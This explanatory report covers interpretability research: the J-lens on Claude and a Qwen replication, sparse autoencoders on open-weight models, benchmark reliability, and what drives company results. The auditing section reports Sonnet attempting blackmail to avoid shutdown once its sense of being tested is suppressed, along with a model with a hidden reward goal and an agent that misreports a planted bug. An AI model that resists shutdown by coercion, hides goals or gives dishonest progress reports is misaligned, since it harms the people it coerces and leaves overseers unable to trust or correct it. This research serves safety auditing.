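Each word also has a direction at each layer that the researchers can use to steer the model. They gave Sonnet a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus. Lindsey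 and colleagues had done a similar experiment with Texas and California, but they first had to train a cross-layer transcoder.

Other directions might also change the model's answers, so the researchers split each concept's representation into a combination of a few J-lens directions and the remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they asked Sonnet to think of something and name it, swapping in another concept's J-lens part put that concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. They scaled both changes to the same size.

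Some tasks didn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. Sonnet then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between deliberate and automatic thought in people.

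### Using the lens to audit Claude

The researchers then applied the lens to a blackmail test in which Sonnet reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before Sonnet had written anything, words such as "leverage", "scandal", "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens. Without any intervention, Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words about artificial situations, Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%), and the share of runs in which it said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%.

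They also returned to the model with the hidden goal. At the start of its replies, "reward" or "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words in the lens, even for a question such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a model trained without the goal, and neither appeared with the logit lens. The result is impressive because the problem had taken teams of auditors a good deal of work. However, the researchers already knew which two words mattered, while a blind auditor would have to pick them out from ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

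In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when a user interrupted a task. They tested it without interruptions, in situations where an AI agent had planted a software bug and needed to report its progress. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. The experiment used task prompts from Anthropic's production training, which outsiders don't have. However, an open model and public tasks might have shown the same effect.

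The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show how the words in its list relate to one another. The researchers couldn't make sense of the list at some layers and positions. They also don't claim that the lens would reveal all deceptive reasoning, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass the lens's directions, as Sonnet's Spanish did.

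### A replication on Qwen

Anthropic shared the work with outside experts before publication and published the responses of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts was Neel Nanda, who had reproduced Anthropic's one-layer results in 2023 and now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

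Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

- Exchanging concepts changed what Qwen reported, though only weakly.
- Tests on several languages and on typing errors worked.
- On questions with a middle step, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related.
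- Tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed.

The two experiments might have failed on Qwen because of mistakes in how they were run or because Qwen is a weaker model. Both had worked well on Claude. Replacing "fight" with "light" made Sonnet end a couplet with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 as it solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If Qwen is weaker at planning and mental arithmetic, these findings depend on a model's ability, though one failed attempt on one model is weak evidence.

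Compute was hardly an obstacle. Nanda used 25 prompts of 128 tokens, and Anthropic had found that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. A coding agent given the paper wrote the software fairly well. The team also tried the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 processors. At an illustrative $3 per processor per hour, that cost $24, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars for a transcoder on the scale of Haiku's.

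Unlike Claude's vocabulary, Qwen's contains many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase, so the lens can express more complicated ideas. On ambiguous sentences, Nanda's team often found tokens meaning "what does this mean". When they steered against these tokens, Qwen became worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. Nanda calls these results preliminary.

He is more doubtful about the blackmail experiment. Removing directions for words like "fake" may simply stop Sonnet from writing that it is in a test, and writing this affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered Sonnet never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test. The hidden-goal result impressed him, but he notes that a model trained to have a planted goal tends to think about that goal all the time, which a real model might not do. He expects the lens to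 be good at suggesting explanations but less good at confirming them.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, were enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain. But they objected that the first draft didn't show ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters human awareness. They proposed an experiment with stimuli of gradually increasing strength, which they depended on Anthropic to run on Claude. A later draft included a related experiment, in which Anthropic blended the names of two countries and found that Claude's middle layers settled abruptly on one of them.

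### OpenAI and Google

Less work of this kind has been published on the commercial models of Anthropic's competitors. Sheshadri and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which used SAEs to find features linked to problematic behaviour. Nanda wrote that he would like to build a J-lens for auditing Gemini, Google's commercial model, and expected it to be moderately useful. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes his team's shift from reverse-engineering models towards testing whether interpretability tools help with tasks that stand in for safety problems.

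Google has a frontier model, ample compute and one of the leading interpretability teams, so a lack of resources can't explain why Anthropic published more. The two companies may have chosen different research, or Google may leave more of its findings unpublished. Nanda's replication on Qwen also had the practical advantage that anyone can check it.

### What outsiders have been allowed to examine

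The evaluation organisation METR has faced this problem since GPT-4, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group's view that nobody could reliably judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning. At that time METR had some non-public access to companies' models, but no formal arrangement guaranteed it.

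By October 2025, METR could examine a company's evidence in much more detail. Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the assessment and could also judge whether the redactions hid anything important. But an unredacted report doesn't let a reader test a feature on new text, and neither do OpenAI's published examples from GPT-4.

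In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The value of these commitments for interpretability depends on what the evaluators are allowed to do. If they can run their own procedures on activations, they will have the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described in 2024, and could, for example, repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with different words removed. If they can only watch, read and ask questions, they will still depend on the company to run it.

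## What researchers did with open-weight models

Releasing a strong model for download gives everyone access to its internals but doesn't change their budgets, teams or skills. If access had been the main obstacle to interpretability research, outsiders should have matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's results soon after strong open-weight models appeared. They did train sparse autoencoders for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though with far smaller dictionaries. Work on open models also produced most of the evidence that sparse autoencoders are less useful than researchers had hoped.

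### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published this estimate in May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer for some abilities. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

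In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes the model's overall ability as close to that of the leading closed models, though the city government has reason to praise a local company.

On these figures, a researcher who wants to study an ability that only closed models have will usually wait months, not years, for an open model that has it. Anyone with enough compute could also repeat Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet on the best open models of 2026, which are far stronger.

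### Dictionaries for models anyone can download

In October 2024, five months after Anthropic's paper on Sonnet, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers, from Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai, trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers, plus a transcoder for each MLP. They trained each of these in two sizes, with 32,768 and 131,072 features. Together the dictionaries have about 172 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model.

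He and colleagues started from OpenAI's TopK design and changed it in three ways:

- They ranked features by their contribution to the reconstruction, which is a feature's value multiplied by the length of its direction. This made it unnecessary to keep resetting every direction to length 1.
- They let many features be active at the start of training and reduced the number to k over the first tenth of the run. Otherwise some features stayed inactive until halfway through.
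- After training, they replaced the fixed number of active features with a threshold, as in Google DeepMind's JumpReLU. A feature's activity then no longer depends on how strongly other features respond.

With the TopK design, about 50 active features per token reconstructed the activations at least as well as about 150 with the older L1 penalty. Dead features were rarely a problem, and He and colleagues did nothing special to prevent them. They trained on SlimPajama, a public text collection, so other groups can use the same data.

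Companies that develop open models have also published dictionaries for them. *Qwen-Scope*, from the Alibaba team that trains the Qwen models, covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. It contains 544 SAEs, counting each layer and sparsity setting separately. The team trained them on its own pretraining data, which outsiders don't have. Another Alibaba group published a set for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Open weights let other people use and check these dictionaries, but Alibaba would have had access to the models without them.

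The Qwen team used its features to debug and train models. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers ranked the active features and found a strong one for Chinese. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. They also penalized such features during fine-tuning to make the mixing less common. To reduce another fault, endless repetition, they steered a model into repeating itself, because reinforcement learning needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to discourage and the model rarely produced them on its own.

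The interpretability start-up Goodfire released SAEs for larger models in January 2025, one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Goodfire started from training settings that Anthropic had published in April 2024, so it could build on Anthropic's engineering without access to Claude. It trained the SAEs on conversations from a public dataset of a million chats. By late 2025, Neuronpedia hosted the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and called that model its biggest yet.

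### Inside DeepSeek R1

In April 2025 Goodfire moved on to DeepSeek R1, a model almost ten times as large, with 671 billion parameters. R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs for R1, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and calls them the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model or for any model of that size. The mathematics SAE has 7,168 inputs and four times as many features (28,672), of which 128 are active at once, according to its settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*.

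Some of the features represent behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking (abandoning one line of thought to try another). Goodfire also made two unexpected observations when it tried to steer R1.

Steering R1 from the start of its chain of thought had no effect. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. The features active in the opening were also quite different from those active in the reasoning that followed.

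The other surprise was how R1 responded to excessive steering. Most models keep returning to the concept and then become incoherent, as Llama did with the Eiffel Tower. With some features, R1 returned to its ordinary behaviour first and became incoherent only at higher strengths. A feature that Goodfire labelled "Answer Quickly", for example, shortened R1's thinking at strengths of 5 to 7 on a scale up to 10. Goodfire hypothesised that R1 detects the disturbance in its activations and compensates. If so, suppressing a behaviour such as dishonesty may be harder in reasoning models. However, Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically.

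Outsiders made these new observations about a strong model three months after its release. Academic groups have also studied reasoning models. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues noticed that these models keep using a characteristic vocabulary, and used SAEs to look for the features behind their reasoning.

Goodfire later trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from Moonshot AI, and used the SAE's features to steer the model's chain of thought during generation. Kimi K2 Thinking appears to be the largest open-weight model for which anyone had described an SAE by late 2026. R1 appears to be the largest with an SAE that anyone can download, since none of the six releases on Goodfire's model page is for Kimi. Public circuit-tracing tools cover much smaller models, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

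| Model | Parameters | Dictionary | Who did the work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 256 dictionaries, up to 131,072 features each | Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes | Full coverage of the model, with better training methods |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Up to 131,072 features at each of 40 layers | Alibaba | Part of a set used to debug and train models |
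| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | One layer | Goodfire | Public tool for finding and steering features |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 28,672 features at one layer (mathematics SAE) | Goodfire | Reasoning features and unusual responses to steering |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | One layer | Goodfire | Steering during the chain of thought |
| GPT-4 | Secret | 16 million features at one layer | OpenAI | Scaling laws for SAEs |
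| Claude 3 Sonnet | Secret | 34 million features at one layer | Anthropic | Interpretable features in a production model |

Outside researchers have worked on very large models, but with much smaller dictionaries than Anthropic's. Anthropic's largest dictionary has 256 times as many features as the largest in *Llama Scope* and about 1,170 times as many as the mathematics dictionary for R1. Small dictionaries miss rare concepts, so these projects do not fully match Anthropic's work.

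Money doesn't fully explain the difference. By the formula and prices used earlier for Anthropic's dictionary, training 34 million features on 10 billion tokens from R1 would take about 20,000 H100 hours and cost $60,000, not counting salaries and failed runs. That would be a more serious obstacle for a university group than for Goodfire, which announced $50 million in new investment the same week it finished releasing its R1 dictionaries. Goodfire may not have wanted a larger dictionary. Writing about its Llama models, it reports that narrower, sparser SAEs than usual are better for steering, though probably worse for classification.

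### Running a trillion parameters

Large open-weight models are hard to study partly because of their design. An ordinary transformer has one MLP in each layer that processes every token, while a *mixture-of-experts* model has many smaller MLPs in each layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. R1, Kimi K2 and the largest model in *Qwen-Scope* are all mixture-of-experts models. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token.

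This design saves computing but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100s. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes, so holding it would take 18 H100s. Goodfire recognised that most independent researchers would have trouble running R1, so it also uploaded databases of the text that activated each feature most strongly. Anyone can search them, but testing a feature on new text or steering with it requires running the model.

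Mixture-of-experts layers also complicate circuit tracing. A transcoder for an ordinary layer imitates one MLP, but a transcoder for a whole mixture-of-experts layer has to imitate the router and all the experts together. SAEs on the residual stream avoid this problem because they work on the experts' combined output. The Qwen team used such SAEs and gave its two mixture-of-experts models wider dictionaries, with up to 64 features per dimension instead of 16, to capture finer distinctions.

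Speed is another difficulty. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how it collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, which a simple program might manage, this would take almost a year. Companies serve models much faster with specialised software called an inference server, but the techniques that make it fast also make activations hard to record:

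- The server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list, so each activation needs a label saying which text it came from.
- It cuts long texts into chunks, and the activations for one document arrive in several pieces.
- It divides the model among eight processors, each of which holds only part of a result at some points in the calculation.

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, to record the residual stream just after each processor had received the combined result, so Goodfire didn't have to assemble the stream from pieces. The processors copied activations to a spare area of their memory and continued computing, while a separate program moved the copies to disk and put them back in order. Goodfire also ran the model on text prepared in advance, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but generates new text one token at a time.

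In Goodfire's setup, a server with eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such servers would finish in six hours, using 480 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,400 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. The compressed activations filled 33 terabytes. At this scale, collecting activations is cheap for a company that has the right software and engineers who understand inference servers.

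Researchers without such engineers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for academic research based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a Python library, and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a large open-weight model already in memory and returns the results (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). Researchers can read and change activations without owning a graphics processor, and many people can share one copy of a model such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Anthropic built a similar tool, Garcon, for its own researchers in 2021.

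NDIF provides the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described, but only to models whose weights are already public. It suits experiments on a few thousand prompts better than dictionary training, which has to process billions of tokens. A company could use the same technology to give outsiders access to a proprietary model without handing over the weights.

### Simpler tools often do better

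Open-weight models also let researchers test whether SAEs are worth the effort. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Lewis Smith and colleagues compared probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, that read either the model's activations or the features of an SAE. The SAE probes did worse and generalised poorly to requests unlike those in their training data. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope.

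One possible cause is *feature absorption*. For example, one feature might represent words starting with S and another might represent a particular word that starts with S. The sparsity penalty is larger when both are active on that word than when only one is, so training may turn the general feature off for that word. The reconstruction is still accurate, but a classifier that relies on the general feature will miss the word.

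Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to fix this by replacing 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "...", so that the same words would appear together less often. On eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, the average score rose by 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B and 1.5% for a small Pythia model. Probes on the original activations still performed better for both models.

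Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in a broader test, which compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets. The test included conditions in which SAE features might be expected to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

Other researchers have reported better results for SAE classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, examines why. One favourable study compared SAE features with an ordinary probe that read only the activations at the last token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probe information from all the tokens, much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the difference in baselines may not explain the whole disagreement,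 because the studies also differed in other ways.

The survey also covers a steering benchmark in which researchers made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. Subtracting average activations, the simple method that beat SAE features in AxBench, scored 84.5. Doing the subtraction with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### Tests against random baselines

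SAE features can lose to a probe and still be meaningful. A more basic concern is that they might look meaningful even if they reflect nothing the model learned. The 2025 study of randomly initialised transformers raised this concern when it found similar automated scores for trained and untrained models. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard measures.

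The two studies weaken claims that rest on automated labels and scores, but they don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, because an insensitive score can fail to separate a good dictionary from a bad one.

Chanin found that many benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are unreliable. Besides repeating benchmarks on the same SAE, he trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each and saved ten checkpoints from every run. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the variants from chance, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several other measures, each starting point gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner mostly by luck.

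Two benchmarks, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), did worse than that. TPP switches off the features linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. SCR tests whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all doctors are male. At some settings, scores on both fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Both benchmarks adapt the method that Marks and colleagues used to remove gender bias. Chanin's finding concerns their use as general measures of quality and doesn't undermine that original result.

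He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, to compare benchmark scores with the truth. At large settings, higher SCR scores correlated with worse SAEs. The most reliable benchmark he tested was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

The evidence that SAE features make worse classifiers than raw activations comes from the kind of test that proved most reliable. The evidence for many reported improvements in SAE design is weaker. For example, Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that masking raised a TPP score by 2.3 points in one setting, but on the SAE that Chanin examined, two single TPP scores had to differ by about 4 to 8 points for the difference to be reliable.

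SAEs are also sensitive to settings that nobody knows how to choose for a real model. In one artificial test in the survey, with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. A researcher can tell that 20 is the better setting here because the true features are known, which isn't the case for Llama or Claude.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

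The main reply to these results is that the experiments tested SAEs on the wrong task. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. According to the survey, a reusable set of features can help with this exploration even if it performs worse on predefined prediction tasks.

Researchers found the features for encoded text and for Sonnet's inner conflict without setting out to look for them, which supports this reply. But discovery is harder to score than detection, because a benchmark requires a right answer and the researcher isn't supposed to have one. Games with hidden behaviours come closest to a benchmark for discovery, since only the organiser knows what the auditor should find, but SAEs helped only occasionally with Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models.

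In October 2025 Goodfire reported deploying SAE probes at the Japanese internet company Rakuten to detect personal information. A company may prefer a slightly less accurate classifier if its staff can see which features the classifier uses. Even so, Goodfire doesn't believe SAEs solve the overall problem of understanding models.

Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest that much of the dispute comes from treating four different claims as one: that an SAE recovers the right features, that a feature's label predicts when it is active, that the model uses the feature in its own computation, and that the feature helps with a task. Showing that one of these is true doesn't guarantee the others.

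Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that an intervention can change a model's answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a direction has two parts, one that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but is normally inactive. Replacing the value along the whole direction carries information from the first part into the second. The answer then changes as the researcher predicted, although the unmodified model never computed it that way. The bridge and Texas experiments still have value, but a successful intervention can't settle how an unmodified model works.

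### Claims that only the owner can check

Researchers need a model's activations to run any of these tests, whether they are training a competing probe, building a partly random dictionary or rerunning a benchmark. Critics have therefore done nearly all of their work on Gemma, Llama, Pythia and Qwen, and their results don't directly address Anthropic's dictionary for Sonnet or OpenAI's for GPT-4. *Llama Scope* (He et al.) lists both companies' training data and ratios of dictionary size to model width as "Proprietary" in its comparison with earlier projects.

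Critics usually test small dictionaries, and one with 34 million features might do better. Outsiders can partly check this with Gemma Scope, which includes dictionaries with about a million features. They could also train a 34-million-feature dictionary on R1 for roughly the price estimated above. If that dictionary also lost to a simple probe, the case for larger dictionaries would be much weaker, though Anthropic could still reply that Claude is different.

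Failed replications, such as those by Nanda's team on Qwen, leave the same uncertainty. Researchers can rule out some explanations by trying other open models, but only someone with access to Claude can run the same code on the model in Anthropic's paper.

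## Access, compute, team size and talent compared as explanations

The best-known results are hard to attribute to any one factor, mainly because the companies behind them had a strong model, plenty of compute, many staff and skilled people all at once. The table compares those results.

| Result | Model | Lowest access that would have been enough | Training compute (FLOP) | Authors | Earliest close precursor from outside | Months until a comparable open-weight result |
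|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable features, October 2023 | Anthropic's one-layer transformer | Activations of any small model | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 24 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, December 2022 | None, since Cunningham and colleagues published first |
| 34 million features, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Reading and writing activations, with gradients for one experiment | About 3 × 10²² | 26 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | 2 for a million features, 8 for a 70-billion-parameter model, no match yet for dictionary size |
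| Golden Gate Claude, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Writing activations, plus the right to serve the altered model | Little beyond the dictionary | 26 on the paper behind it | *Activation Addition*, 2023 | About 12, informally |
| 16 million features, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Reading and writing activations | 1 to 7 × 10²² | 9 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | 2 for a million features |
| Gemma Scope, summer 2024 | Gemma 2 | Weights, which are public | About 6 × 10²² | 10 | Marks and colleagues, March 2024 | 0 |
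| Attribution graphs, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Weights | About 2 × 10²³ | 27 | Dunefsky and colleagues, June 2024 | 2, on much smaller models |

The compute figures for Claude and GPT-4 are the earlier estimates, which depend on guesses about each model's size. The first figure is more reliable because Bricken and colleagues published the sizes needed to calculate it. By the same formula, their largest dictionary would have taken under five hours on one H100, or about $13 at $3 an hour. Even allowing for many repeated runs, processing power can't have set Anthropic apart in 2023.

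Outsiders showed the core of each method on a small model, usually eight or nine months before a company applied it to a large one. That counts against the idea that only people in companies had the necessary insight. But outsiders also built on company research. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were trying to undo the superposition that Anthropic had described a few months earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

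The last column depends on what "comparable" means. A researcher could steer Gemma with a million-feature dictionary two months after the Sonnet paper, but nobody appears to have published a dictionary of 34 million features for any open-weight model. A lack of suitable models can't explain this, because Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had been out for ten months when the Sonnet paper appeared.

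### What headcounts and author counts measure

By June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had grown from 17 to 18 people, and the company wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and most outside groups do not seem to have published comparable counts.

The available staffing figures are too broad to show the size of interpretability teams because they cover all safety work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety staff at under 5% of employees at each of five large AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Some outsiders estimate a company's safety staff from how much it publishes, so comparing those estimates with the company's output would be circular.

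Anthropic estimated that the field had about 50 full-time positions worldwide, which means the company employed about a third of the field. If skill and luck had been spread evenly, about a third of the notable results would have come from Anthropic anyway. Only the share above a third needs a special explanation, such as access to Claude.

Author counts are easier to find, but they show how many people a paper credits, which depends on a group's customs as well as on the work. The Sonnet paper has 26 authors and the team had 18 members a month later, so at least eight authors must have worked elsewhere in the company or left. An author who worked on the project for eight months counts the same as one who helped for two weeks, and the people who trained Sonnet and ran the cluster are not counted. Adding up counts across papers can also count people twice, because the same 27 people signed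 both attribution-graph papers.

Even so, training a very large dictionary did not require a team as large as Anthropic's 26. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's paper had about a third as many authors as Anthropic's, but its dictionary had more live features. Anthropic examined individual features in much more detail, which may be what many of the extra people worked on.

Anthropic probably spent more on people than on processors. Seventeen people working for eight months comes to about 11 person-years. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an undated job notice, offers a salary of $340,000 to $425,000. If the average team member cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $3.4 million, roughly 50 times the estimated $69,000 for the largest dictionary. The team had other projects, so this is an upper limit, but halving it would not change the conclusion. In Latent Space's *The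 Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 podcast interview, Emmanuel Ameisen says the attribution-graph work took "millions" and "tens of people", but he was joking about how much effort it took to discover that Claude plans, so the figures are only a rough indication.

### Researchers who moved

Companies also hired people who had done some of the outside work. Three authors of the Sonnet paper had earlier co-written outside papers that it cites:

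- Hoagy Cunningham had trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia.
- Monte MacDiarmid had worked on *Activation Addition*.
- Alex Tamkin had worked on codebook features, a way of fine-tuning a model so that its activations become sums of a few vectors from a fixed list.

Wes Gurnee followed the same route a little later. He studied open-weight models as a student at MIT before co-writing the 2025 paper on Haiku.

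Researchers also moved between companies and out of them. Jeff Wu and William Saunders were among the OpenAI researchers who used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons in 2023. By the time Sharkey and colleagues published their review in 2025, Wu had joined Anthropic and Saunders was at METR. Neel Nanda left Anthropic for independent research and then, according to the podcast AXRP (2023), joined DeepMind. Callum McDougall worked on the Sonnet paper and then on Gemma Scope 2.

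Cunningham's case comes closest to holding talent constant. He found readable features in small models before joining Anthropic, where he helped apply much the same method to Sonnet. He was presumably about as able in 2023 as in 2024, so his ability alone doesn't explain the larger result. But the move gave him access to Claude, a cluster and two dozen collaborators all at once, so nobody can say which mattered most.

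Access may have attracted these people. Ameisen says he left Anthropic's fine-tuning team for interpretability because the field fascinated him and because he grew more interested in how the company's models worked as they improved. He also describes a meeting where someone asked how many members of the interpretability team had joined at least partly because they had read one of its papers, and everyone raised a hand.

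That suggests a loop in which access and compute help produce striking papers, and those papers attract people who write more of them. But the show of hands is weak evidence about how much access itself matters. It included only people who had joined, and many of the team's early papers, such as *Toy Models of Superposition*, needed no large model. People may have joined for the ideas or the colleagues.

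Many talented people also work without access to a commercial model. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had supervised about 50 junior researchers, and that newcomers could often produce papers for leading conferences after a few months of weekly supervision. Seven of the 50 now work at major AI companies. For his best-known early result, Nanda studied the weights of a small transformer that adds with Fourier transforms, a model that almost anyone could train.

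Hiring complicates comparisons between companies and outsiders. When a company recruits a researcher who might otherwise have scaled up a method on Llama, the company produces one more result and outsiders produce one fewer. The publications would show a company with access pulling ahead of outsiders without it, even if the hire had caused the whole gap. The delays in the table may therefore overstate the effect of access.

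### Cases in which some factors were missing

A few cases come close to separating the four explanations.

Arb Research's 2025 review lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none at xAI or Meta. It describes xAI's safety teams as nominally focused on misuse and Meta's safety work as integrated into its capabilities research. Meta did publish some related work, including a method for making models more robust by training them against changes to an internal refusal feature. But outsiders have done most of the well-known interpretability work on Llama, although Meta had the weights first and far more processors than any of them. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so it may have missed something. If the review is roughly right, access and compute do not produce interpretability research unless a company also decides to do it.

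Anthropic decided to do interpretability research early, largely because of who worked there. In its job notice, the company calls interpretability one of its core research bets and traces the work to projects that team members did before it was founded, including *Zoom in*. Talent and priorities are nearly impossible to separate as explanations in Anthropic's case, since the people who knew how to do this research also helped make it a priority.

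Google DeepMind had a frontier model, compute and an experienced team both before and after it turned away from fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Access, compute, team size and talent can't explain this change, because none of them changed much. The team changed direction because its results were disappointing, and it now chooses problems that are important to safety and where it has a comparative advantage.

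Goodfire's observations about DeepSeek R1 show that a team with money and engineers can discover new things about a strong model without having a proprietary frontier model of its own. This example doesn't separate the effect of money from that of talent, though, because Nanda names Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at DeepMind, as Goodfire's chief scientist.

Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at DeepMind looked for chess problems that the company's program AlphaZero could solve and top grandmasters could not. They built a curriculum around a concept that AlphaZero had learned, and the grandmasters, some of them former world champions, learned to use it. Nanda calls this one of his two favourite successes in the field and knows of no other case in which researchers extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but outsiders could study Leela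 Chess Zero, a free program of the same kind that volunteers had built and that also plays better than any human. DeepMind still achieved the result first, so its advantage must have been something other than access to a superhuman model, perhaps the idea or the ability to enlist world champions.

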